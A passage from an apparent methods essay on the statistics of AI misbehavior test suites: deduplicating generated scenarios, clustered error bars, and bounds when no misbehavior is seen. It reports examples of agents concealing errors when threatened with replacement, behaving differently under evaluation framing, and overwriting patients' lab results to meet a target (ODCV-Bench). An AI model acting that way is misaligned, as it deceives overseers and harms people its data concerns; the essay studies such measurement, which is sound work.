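2. Give every sequence a random number and record the smallest number in each text. Two texts have the same smallest number with probability s, because any sequence in the combined list is equally likely to have it, and a share s of them appear in both texts.
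3. Repeat this until each text has 9,000 recorded numbers, and divide them into 450 bands of 20.
4. Compare two texts directly only if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one band. A program can look up matching bands, so it doesn't have to go through every pair.
5. Calculate the edit similarity of the remaining pairs. This is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Pairs above 0.8 count as duplicates.
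6. Link the duplicates into groups and keep one text from each group.

Two texts with similarity s agree on a whole band with probability s²⁰, so they reach the fifth step with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That probability is about 2% at a similarity of 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8.

Lee and colleagues found that 3% of the documents in C4, a collection of web pages, and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had near-duplicates. Many of the C4 duplicates were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places, products or dates, like variants of a template.

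On scenarios, these settings can both miss near-duplicates and delete unrelated cases. Suppose a variant of a 600-word scenario changes 30 words, none of them close together. Each changed word alters five sequences, so the overlap falls to about 0.6. The program compares such a pair less than 2% of the time, although 95% of the words are the same. Suppose instead that two unrelated 200-word stories follow the same 1,000-word description of the tools. Their overlap is about 0.71, so the program compares them about 40% of the time. When it does, it deletes one of them, because their edit similarity is above 0.8.

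A researcher should therefore remove shared instructions before comparing scenarios. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another fingerprinting method, also wrongly matched long documents in a multilingual training collection, so the developers stopped using it to discard texts of more than 6,000 characters.

### Comparing embeddings

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the method that many later projects use to find duplicates by meaning:

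1. Compute an embedding for each item with an existing model.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with K-means.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the center of the cluster and delete the rest.

Clustering only saves computation. On a set of 440 million captioned images, it reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of tens of thousands. A suite of 2,000 scenarios has about two million pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds, so a researcher can skip clustering. Comparing every pair also finds duplicates that K-means would have put in different clusters.

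In web text, strict similarity thresholds found documents that differed by only a few words, such as a name or a location. Looser thresholds also removed separately written advertisements for the same brand of shoes. When half of the images in a dataset were deleted, a model trained on the rest reached 68.3% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 68.7% for a model trained on all of them, so the deleted images were nearly redundant for training. A scenario suite has no such test, so a researcher who deletes half of its scenarios and gets a different misbehavior rate can't tell which rate is better.

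### Rewritten duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training data that contain rewritten versions of benchmark questions. They had models produce such versions and used them to compare cosine similarity with word-based measures. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, includes murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logic trees. For these, a model wrote new stories from the same trees, which is very close to writing new variants of a template.

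In most cases, cosine similarity separated the rewritten pairs better than the overlap of two-word and three-word sequences, the Jaccard overlap of words, or ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The evidence consists of plotted distributions, so it supports a ranking of the measures but not an estimate of how many rewritten scenarios a particular threshold would catch.

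Spiesberger and colleagues also searched the training data of Olmo 3 for texts equivalent to benchmark problems, and checked how many of these pairs the usual filters would remove. The most effective filter, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.3% for the simpler MBPP. MinHash combined with a check for shared 13-word sequences removed less than 0.1% of the pairs for either benchmark.

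This comparison favors embeddings because an embedding search found the pairs, and it can't reveal duplicates that the search missed. Olmo's developers had also already filtered the data for copied text, which probably removed some of the easier cases. Embeddings didn't always work, since a code-embedding model with a threshold of 0.8 removed only 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed but the underlying algorithm was the same. These pairs resemble the Harrow Freight and vineyard scenarios, which have the same temptation in different stories.

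### Where thresholds come from

A cosine threshold of 0.85 is common but often poorly justified. Lingo and Chhajer used it for generated ideas. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variations of mathematics problems, relies on earlier literature and calls 0.85 widely recognized. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) chose 0.85 "conservatively rather than through a formal sensitivity analysis." Other projects use different thresholds. *Fine-T2I* (2026) uses 0.8 for image-generation prompts, and Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Amateur to Master*, used 0.9 to remove generated training text that was too close to a benchmark.

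Abbas and colleagues adjusted the threshold by hand until the dataset had the size they wanted. This is sensible when a training budget determines the size, but it makes no sense for counting independent scenarios, because a researcher who wants 500 can choose a threshold that leaves 500.

The same similarity score can also correspond to very different rates of real duplicates. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check pairs of web pages at each level of similarity, and 37.5% of the pairs between 0.99 and 1 were false positives, as were 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. In the search by Spiesberger and colleagues, 60% to 85% of the pairs above 0.8 were real duplicates, and they suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. The two studies used different embedding models, kinds of text and definitions of a duplicate, so a researcher can't use either result to interpret a threshold of 0.85 for a scenario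 suite.

Li and colleagues reduced the errors by requiring more than one match. Each match adds points according to its similarity, from 2 points at 0.90 to 8 points at 0.99, and the program deletes a page only if its total exceeds 10. This cut the false positives in the highest range from 37.5% to 28%, which is still high for a suite where each deleted scenario might be the only one of its kind.

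Linking matches into groups can put dissimilar scenarios together. If scenarios A and C each have a similarity of 0.85 with B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.85² − 1, or about 0.45, but all three still end up in one group. Longer chains can join scenarios that have nothing in common.

A better way to set a threshold is to sample 20 or 30 pairs from each similarity range in the suite itself, read them, and record how many share a template. Changing the threshold afterwards takes almost no compute, because the embeddings stay the same.

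### Asking a model

A language model can judge whether two scenarios have the same skeleton, but its answer depends on what it is asked. *SEA-Guard* (2026) has a model decide whether an original prompt and a rewritten one are semantically equivalent. For the Harrow Freight and dental supplier scenarios, the answer to that question could well be no, because the firms, people and dates differ.

Spiesberger and colleagues gave the judge more specific instructions. For CodeForces, it had to ignore the story around each problem, identify the actual task and the key insight, and then compare the two. For a scenario suite, the judge might similarly have to identify what the assistant stands to lose, what it did wrong and how it could hide this.

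On 190 hand-labeled pairs, the judge recognized at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. But it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other.

Small error rates matter when there are many pairs. The suite of 2,000 scenarios has 1,950,000 pairs that don't share a template. If the judge wrongly accepted only 0.5% of them, it would create 9,750 false links, or about 12 on average between any two of the 40 templates. A program that put every linked pair in the same group would then put the whole suite into one group. To avoid this, it would have to require most of the pairs in a group to match.

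Checking two million pairs also takes a lot of model requests. *VL-Dedup* (2026), a method for captioned images, reduces the number by asking a model only about pairs in the same cluster. If the clusters are based on embeddings, however, the judge would probably never see the Harrow Freight and vineyard scenarios together, though it would be most useful for pairs like this. The model could instead describe each scenario's skeleton in a standard form, and the descriptions could then be grouped. This takes 2,000 requests and could put the two scenarios together, though a person should still check a sample of the groups.

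### How deletion changes the rate

Suppose a generator writes 2,000 scenarios in separate requests and uses one template for 1,200 of them. The tested model misbehaves in 40% of these. The other 800 scenarios are spread evenly over 40 templates, and the model misbehaves in 5% of each. There are two natural ways to calculate a misbehavior rate:

- Over all scenarios, the model misbehaves in 480 + 40 = 520 of 2,000, or 26%.
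- Over all templates, the average rate is (0.4 + 40 × 0.05)/41, or 5.9%.

The 26% is how often the model misbehaves in scenarios this generator writes from this brief, while the 5.9% is how often it misbehaves in a typical template, with the generator's most common plot counting no more than any other. If the generator writes that plot so often because of an accident of its training, the 5.9% is usually more informative. But a report that gives only the 5.9% omits that the model misbehaves 40% of the time in one situation, which may be the most important result in the suite.

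Keeping one variant of each template estimates the 5.9%. In practice, though, a similarity filter removes some variants of a template and leaves others. The rate then depends on how many variants of the large template survive, as the table shows for a filter that leaves the other 800 scenarios alone:

| Variants left in the large template | Scenarios left in the suite | Expected misbehavior rate |
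|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2,000 | 26% |
| 600 | 1,400 | 20% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 20 | 820 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 801 | 5.0% |

The tested model behaves the same way in every row, so a researcher who picks a threshold out of habit is also choosing which misbehavior rate to report. The rates in the middle of the table describe neither the generator's output nor a typical template.

Which variant you keep can matter as much as how many you keep. Suppose every template has two versions, and only the longer one includes a sentence saying that someone reads the change log. If the model conceals its error in 20% of the shorter versions and none of the longer ones, keeping the longer versions gives a rate of 0% and keeping the shorter ones gives 20%. Keeping one version of each template at random gives 10% on average, the same as the rate before deletion. The choice made almost no difference for Abbas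 and colleagues, whose models reached 66.7% to 66.9% accuracy whether the researchers kept the most typical images, the least typical ones or random ones.

### What deletion loses

Deleting all but one variant of each template loses information unless the variants always agree. In the usual suite of 2,000 scenarios from 40 templates, keeping one variant per template leaves 40 scenarios and a standard error of 4.7 points, whatever the value of ρ. With all its variants, the suite is equivalent to 78 independent cases if ρ is 0.5 (a standard error of 3.4 points) and 339 if ρ is 0.1 (1.6 points).

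Researchers also can't estimate ρ from the smaller suite, since that requires at least two variants of some templates. They therefore can't tell afterwards whether the deletion was necessary.

Deleting near-duplicates can also destroy the most informative comparisons in a suite, such as the two Harrow Freight scenarios that differ only in the sentence about the change log. Researchers who write such pairs deliberately should label them and exclude them from deduplication.

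The remaining scenarios aren't necessarily independent either. If the 40 templates share ten temptations, as in the earlier example, each of the 40 scenarios still has a correlation of 0.2 with three others. The effective sample size is then 40/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 25, and the standard error is 6.0 points instead of 4.7.

An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that different items can share a structure that a search for duplicates would miss. They trained a model on rewritten versions of half of the MuSR mysteries. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by the same amount on the other half, but stayed flat on a different set of detective stories. The model evidently learned something from the first half that also applied to the second. The experiment measured training transfer rather than agreement between test results, so it doesn't give a value for ρ.

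Deleting near-duplicates can't add templates, so the suite of 2,000 scenarios, which has 40 templates, will have at most 40 afterwards. Rejecting repeats during generation is more useful, because the generator can replace each rejected scenario with a new one.

### Deleting, clustering or reweighting

A researcher who has already run the suite doesn't need to delete anything. One alternative is to keep every scenario and compute a clustered standard error. Another is to reweight, which means calculating a rate for each template and averaging these rates. The table compares the methods on the suite with one large template, assuming that the researcher wants to generalize to new templates:

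| Method | Misbehavior rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one random variant per template | 5.9% on average | 3.7 |
| Keep all scenarios and average over templates | 5.9% | 0.9 |
| Keep all scenarios and cluster by template, with the CR2 correction | 26% | 13.3 |

Deletion and reweighting estimate the same quantity, but deletion is about four times less precise here because it keeps only one result from each template. In about 8% of cases, the 41 remaining scenarios would show no misbehavior. The 0.9 is also somewhat optimistic, since it depends on a single high-rate template, and another set of 41 templates could contain none or several.

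Reweighting is the better choice when the sizes of the templates are accidental and the researcher wants to describe a typical template. But the reweighted average depends on what counts as a template. If a careful reader divided the large template into ten smaller ones, each with a misbehavior rate of 40%, the average would rise from 5.9% to (10 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.05)/50 = 12%. The rate over all scenarios would still be 26%, because it doesn't depend on how the scenarios are grouped. A researcher who reweights should state the rule for grouping scenarios and check how much the result changes under other reasonable rules.

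Keeping every scenario and clustering by template is right when the templates' shares of the suite are meaningful or equal. If every template has 50 variants, the rate over all scenarios equals the average over templates, so no choice of weights is needed. In the uneven suite, the standard error is 13.3 points mainly because the 26% depends on one template, and no correction can make that estimate reliable for new templates. If the claim covers only what this generator writes in separate requests, the binomial standard error of 1.0 point is correct.

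Deleting near-duplicates is most useful before the tested model has run, if each run is expensive and the variants are likely to give the same result. The researcher can then use the money saved to run new templates. It is also reasonable to delete exact copies at this stage. After the runs, the researcher already has the results and can keep the duplicates but give them less weight.

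## Rare misbehavior: clean results and isolated hits

When a model never misbehaves in a suite, the usual standard errors don't work. The observed rate p is 0, so p(1 − p)/n is 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Clustering by template doesn't help, because every template has the same rate and the clustered standard error is also 0. A cluster bootstrap resamples the same clean templates and gives 0% each time. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient has an adverse reaction. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, point out that the common approximate intervals don't work in that case and that studies often report no interval at all.

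### The rule of three

If the true misbehavior rate is p, then n independent scenarios all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 2,000 independent scenarios shows the misbehavior, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is just under 0.15%. At any higher rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

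The rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, gives almost the same number, 0.15% for 2,000 scenarios. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote the classic discussion of the rule of three in 1983. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their operations. They advised using it only for samples larger than 30.

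Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the exact formula to plan studies. Up to 31% of patients who receive a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin can expect permanent hearing loss. To show with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings this below 31%, doctors would need seven patients, none of whom loses hearing. By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that a misbehavior rate is below 1% takes 299 independent scenarios, all clean, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

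The bound also depends on how well the researchers can detect the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In a scenario suite, the judge model has to detect the misbehavior. If it catches only half of all misbehaviors, 0.15% is the bound on the rate of detected misbehavior, and the bound on the actual rate is 0.3%.

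### Forty clean templates

All of this assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the variants of a template always agree, the suite of 2,000 contains 40 independent results, none showing misbehavior. The exact bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, which is 48 times as high as 0.15%.

The 7.2% upper bound holds even if the variants don't always agree. Let θ again be a template's own misbehavior rate. The chance that all 50 of its variants are clean is (1 − θ)⁵⁰, which is at most 1 − θ, the chance that a single variant is clean. The average of 1 − θ over all the templates the generator could write is 1 − p, so the chance that 40 independent templates are all clean is at most (1 − p)⁴⁰. A researcher can therefore report 7.2% without knowing the correlation ρ within templates, provided that the generator wrote the templates independently.

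This bound is often too cautious because it counts only one of the 50 variants of each template. Lowering it requires an assumption about how misbehavior is distributed across templates.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model assumes that the template rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, which follow from the overall rate and the intraclass correlation:

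a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that all m variants of a template come out clean is a product of m factors:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

The first factor is 1 − p, the chance that one variant is clean. Each later factor is the chance that the next variant is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. These factors rise toward 1 because each clean variant makes it more likely that the model behaves well on that template.

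Suppose that the true rate is 1%, ρ is 0.5, and the suite has 40 templates with 50 variants each:

1. The parameters are a = 0.01 and b = 0.99.
2. The product is 0.99 × 1.99/2 × 2.99/3 × … × 49.99/50, or about 0.956. So 4.4% of templates show at least one misbehavior.
3. The chance that all 40 templates come out clean is 0.956⁴⁰, or about 0.165.

A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would thus get a clean result about one time in six. With 2,000 independent scenarios, the chance would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

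To calculate an upper bound, the researcher raises p until the chance of a clean result falls to 5%. The table gives the bounds for several values of ρ. Its last column shows the bounds a researcher would get by putting the effective sample size into the exact formula instead.

| ρ | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, exact formula with effective sample size |
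|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 in a billion | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.43% | 0.88% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.74 | 38% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 67% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The last two columns differ by about a factor of two at moderate ρ, so Kaur's warning against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial interval matters for a clean result.

The beta-binomial bound isn't necessarily the better one, however. Under a beta distribution with an overall rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.5, about 2.3% of templates have a rate above 10%, and another 2.2% have a rate between 1% and 10%. The second group adds little to the overall rate, but many of its templates will show at least one misbehavior in 50 variants, which makes a clean result less likely. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves about half the time in 2% of templates and never in the rest. The overall rate is still 1% and ρ is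 still 0.5, but the chance of a clean result is 45%, and the upper bound is 3.7%.

A clean suite can't show which of these descriptions is right or be used to estimate ρ, because all its results are the same. The researcher has to estimate ρ another way, for example from an older model that did misbehave on the same templates, or by lowering the judge's cutoff until some rollouts count as misbehavior. Both estimates are rough, because ρ changes with the model and the behavior. It therefore makes sense to print the 7.2% next to any smaller bound and to state the assumption behind the smaller one.

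### Falsely clean results

Kaur calls a clean result for an unsafe model a false certification. Clustering always makes this more likely at a given true rate. A template's chance of coming out clean, (1 − θ)ᵐ, rises more when θ falls than it drops when θ rises by the same amount, so the average chance is higher when θ varies across templates than when all templates have the same rate.

Kaur is at APIsec Research Labs. APIsec sells automated security testing for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, so it may benefit from doubts about existing safety tests. But anyone can check these calculations.

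Kaur calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would give a clean result 59.4% of the time, and even the largest suite in the comparison, with 2,100 questions, would do so 12.2% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, AdvBench would give a clean result only 0.5% of the time, so it is large enough to detect harms this common. These figures assume independent prompts. If AdvBench's prompts formed 52 groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the beta-binomial model would raise the 0.5% to 2.6%.

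Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates. For the suite of 2,000, suppose a model misbehaves either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If the scenarios are independent, a clean result is about 24,000 times as likely at the lower rate. In the beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.5, it is 2.5 times as likely, so a reader who thought the two rates equally plausible beforehand should still give the higher one a probability of nearly 30%.

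### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound is a pessimistic limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers go into later calculations. For example, a developer might multiply 7.2% by the 10,000 sessions it expects to resemble the suite. The resulting 720 misbehaviors would also be a pessimistic limit, but someone comparing that number with the expected harm from other sources could easily mistake it for a forecast.

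Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis instead. The researcher states a prior, a distribution of plausible rates based on everything known beforehand, and updates it with the data. They add that default priors, which supposedly contain no information, can give conflicting results. If each of the 40 clean templates counts as one case, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an updated average rate of 2.4%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 1.2%. A prior with an average of 1%, perhaps based on similar models and given the weight of 100 earlier cases, gives 0.7%.

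A developer can choose a favorable prior for a Bayesian estimate, and with only 40 templates that choice greatly affects the result. A report that gives a Bayesian estimate should therefore also give the bound, which needs no prior.

### Hits in a single template

Suppose the model misbehaves in 20 of the 2,000 scenarios, and all 20 are variants of one template. The misbehavior rate is 1%. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points and an interval of 0.6% to 1.4%.

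The template rates are 0.4 for one template and 0 for the other 39. Their variance is 0.004, so the standard error is √(0.004/40), or 1 point, the same as the overall rate. The two are always equal when all the misbehavior is in one of several equally large templates, whether the model misbehaved in one variant or in all 50. The interval with the t multiplier runs from −1% to 3%, and a cluster bootstrap gives 0% to 3%. Both intervals include zero, but the true rate can't be zero because the model misbehaved 20 times.

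A repeat of the study would probably give a different rate. If one in 40 of the templates the generator could write is like this one, a new set of 40 would have a 36% chance of containing none, which would give a clean result, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would give a rate of about 2% or higher.

The 1% rate also depends on how many other templates the suite contains. With 80 templates and the same single bad one, the rate would be 0.5%. The suite supports two more specific statements: the model misbehaved in 20 of 50 variants of this template, and 1 of 40 templates showed any misbehavior. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of templates with any misbehavior is 0.06% to 13.2%.

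Getting a useful rate would take many more templates. If one in 40 shows the behavior, a researcher needs about 640 templates to find 16 of them. Even then, the standard error would be about a quarter of the rate, or more if these templates differ among themselves. It is usually cheaper, and more informative, to study the one template first:

1. Read the transcripts. All 20 hits may come from one mistake in the template or one misreading by the judge.
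2. Compare the 20 variants in which the model misbehaved with the 30 in which it didn't. In the Harrow Freight template, the model might conceal its error only when the threat of replacement comes from Joan Pratt herself.
3. Write new variants that change one feature at a time, such as the threat, the sender or the chance of discovery, and run each several times.
4. Put the feature that seems to matter into new templates with different stories, such as the vineyard. If the model misbehaves there too, the behavior isn't peculiar to one text.

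The new templates shouldn't count toward the original 1%, because the researcher wrote them to provoke a behavior already seen. They can have a separate rate, which describes how the model acts in situations with that feature.

In a pilot study, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave models the same 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless. They presented each one as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. A judge found harmful compliance in 48 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 840 responses, or 5.7%, and 29 of the 48 came from a single request. Without that request, the rate would be 2.4%. The binomial standard error of the 5.7% rate is 0.8 points, but the standard error clustered by request is about 3.5 points.

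### When the cluster bootstrap fails

Burnat and Davidson also compared the base and instruct versions of the OLMo model to test whether post-training had changed how it responds to the evaluation framing. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by request gave a p-value of 0.025 for harmful compliance, which would usually count as significant. With a cluster bootstrap of 1,000 resamples, the p-value rose to 0.18. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods nearly agreed, at 0.050 and 0.062.

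The bootstrap failed because some resamples contained hardly any harmful responses, which makes log-odds estimates unstable. In 26 of the 1,000 resamples the regression produced no usable estimate, and in others its standard error was very large. Each request, including the one that produced 29 of the instruct model's 48 harmful responses, is missing from about 36% of such resamples.

The estimated effect was fairly stable and kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. Burnat and Davidson attribute the p-value of 0.18 to a known flaw of this bootstrap with few clusters and rare events, and rely on the 0.025. Their diagnosis is plausible, but clustered standard errors are also unreliable with 20 clusters, so the evidence is probably weaker than a p-value of 0.025 suggests.

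Counting requests avoids the regression. In a related comparison, Burnat and Davidson found that the instruct model complied harmfully less often under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing on six requests, with no difference on the other 14. If the framing had no effect, all six would differ in the same direction about one time in 32. This calculation treats the request that produced most of the harmful responses as one case among six.

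### Four in 328

Published results don't always give enough information for such calculations. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023. According to Kaur, the card reports that the model's responses to exactly four of 328 held-out prompts were scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts.

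However, the model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. This per-response rate is the one that matters to users, since they receive single responses. The card also reports that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four cases. With an overall rate of around 1%, that indicates a strong correlation between responses to the same prompt.

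Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the launch announcement, gives no counts. It reports only that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses in an internal test on a large set of harmful prompts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly the results depended on one another.

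Kaur proposes a list of fields to fill in for every clean result. The following ones concern the number of cases:

- the trial unit, such as a prompt or a whole red-teaming campaign
- the number of trials and the number of harmful events, counted in the same unit
- the number of responses generated per prompt
- the intraclass correlation, estimated from the run or given as an upper limit, and the effective sample size
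- the exact upper bound for the nominal number of trials
- a second upper bound that allows for clustering, from a beta-binomial model or from generalized estimating equations, a regression method for correlated results

Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial when the expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer. The same would apply to a generator that rewrites its scenarios in response to the tested model's answers.

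The list has two weaknesses for a suite built from templates. It defines group size as the number of responses per prompt, so a researcher who follows it literally would enter 1 for the suite of 2,000 and get an effective sample size of 2,000. It also has no field for the number of templates. A reader who knows that a clean suite has 40 templates can calculate the 7.2% bound without estimating ρ, while the exact bound based on all 2,000 trials would be 0.15%.

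## What published misbehavior studies count as one case

When calculating error bars, published misbehavior studies can count a single run, a scenario, a family of scenarios or a whole suite as one case. The choice can change the width of an interval by a factor of three or more, and readers often have to work out from the methods section which unit a study used.

### Regenerating the whole suite

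Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors. They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behavior, which gives 300 rollouts per rate and 19,200 in total. Their error bars show the standard deviation of the three suites' elicitation rates, so each suite counts as one case and there are three cases for each model and behavior.

This method has the advantage of not needing an estimate of ρ. Each new suite brings new conversations and judge scores, and may bring new scenarios, so the spread between suites reflects all of these. Suppose that every suite had ten newly generated base scenarios with ten versions each. At a rate of 40% and a ρ of 0.5, the rates of different suites would have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, while the binomial formula for 100 rollouts would give 4.9.

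The error bars are easy to misread because they show how much a single suite of 100 varies, while the standard error of the average of three suites is smaller by a factor of 1.7. A standard deviation estimated from three numbers is also very rough. If the rates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. A 95% interval for the average therefore extends about 2.5 observed standard deviations in each direction, and a bar of one standard deviation contains the generator's long-run rate only about 77% of the time.

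Regenerating the suite also can't show that the generator uses few plots. Suppose it has only ten plots for a behavior, and the model misbehaves in every version of four of them and in no version of the other six. If the generator picks a plot at random for each scenario, suites of 100 will have misbehavior rates of about 40%, give or take 5 points. Three suites will agree well, although the 40% rests on ten situations. A different generator with ten other plots could easily have two that trigger misbehavior, or six. Across such generators, the rate would have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

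Other experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest the choice of generator does matter. When they asked four models to write politically sensitive questions, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy.

Scores also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. In one test, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become increasingly energetic during a conversation, then had four models run the same scenarios on it and on an ordinary version. The two versions differed by only 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but by about 6 points when the other three did. The benchmark suites used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage, so their error bars don't include this variation.

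Gupta and colleagues report that elicitation rates generally varied little between repeated suites. They don't claim that the rates would carry over to other tests, and they call direct comparisons with existing benchmarks unreliable. Their evidence on model rankings is somewhat better. In a study of self-preferential bias, they varied the number of seed examples, the conversation length and the evaluator's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models in nearly every configuration. The order of the other three changed, particularly with reasoning effort.

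### Ten base scenarios with five versions each

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much scores vary within a scenario. They ran each of 50 scenarios five times and, in a separate experiment, ran five versions of each of ten base scenarios. In both experiments, the scores in a group varied least when their average was very high or very low.

Part of this pattern would appear even between unrelated scenarios, so what matters for ρ is how many groups lie near the extremes. Take two invented sets of ten base scenarios, each with an overall misbehavior rate of 50%:

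- In the first, the model always misbehaves in four base scenarios, never in four others, and half the time in the remaining two. The variance between base scenarios is 0.2 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so ρ is 0.8.
- In the second, the model misbehaves half the time in all ten, so ρ is 0.

Both sets fit the same curve of spread against average, but Gupta and colleagues describe some scenarios as consistently effective and others as consistently ineffective, which is closer to the first set. So ρ was probably well above zero. If ρ was 0.8, the 50 rollouts would be equivalent to about 12 independent cases.

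A more exact value would require the individual scores, but the post shows only a plot. Even with the scores, an estimate from ten groups would be rough. The configuration files are public, though, and repeating the experiment with 40 base scenarios would take only 200 rollouts.

Comparing the two experiments could also show whether rewording a scenario adds anything beyond rerunning it. If results vary no more across five versions of a scenario than across five runs of one version, the rewording didn't help estimate the rate. The curves have the same general shape, so rewording may have added little, but the shape alone doesn't show how large the difference was.

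### Resampling whole scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to estimate ρ. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

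Every scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. The "mandated" version orders the agent to ensure the result, while the "incentivized" version only says what depends on it. This gives 80 runs per model, minus a few that failed for technical reasons. In the current version of the benchmark, violation rates across 12 models range from 0% to 62.8%.

Li and colleagues computed error bars by resampling the 40 scenarios 10,000 times, keeping both versions of each scenario together. Grok 4.20's rate of 62.8% has an interval of 48.7% to 76.2%. Treating the 78 valid runs as independent would have narrowed the interval to between 52.1% and 73.5%.

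They also list how many scenarios led each model to a violation in both versions, in one or in neither. This is enough to calculate ρ:

1. For GPT-5.5, the counts are 6, 5 and 29. That makes 17 violations in 80 runs, so p is 0.2125.
2. Two unrelated runs would get different results with probability 2p(1 − p), or 33.5%.
3. The two versions actually got different results in 5 of 40 scenarios, or 12.5%.
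4. Correlation reduces disagreement by the factor 1 − ρ. So ρ is 1 − 12.5/33.5, or 0.63.

The same calculation for the 11 models with any violations gives:

| Model | Violation in both versions | In one version | In neither | ρ | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 10 | 3 | 27 | 0.82 | 44 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11 | 6 | 21 | 0.66 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14 | 7 | 19 | 0.64 | 49 |
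| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 5 | 29 | 0.63 | 49 |
| Grok 4.20 | 21 | 7 | 11 | 0.62 | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 | 6 | 27 | 0.60 | 50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13 | 9 | 18 | 0.54 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 9 | 21 | 0.51 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 9 | 24 | 0.45 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 11 | 21 | 0.39 | 58 |
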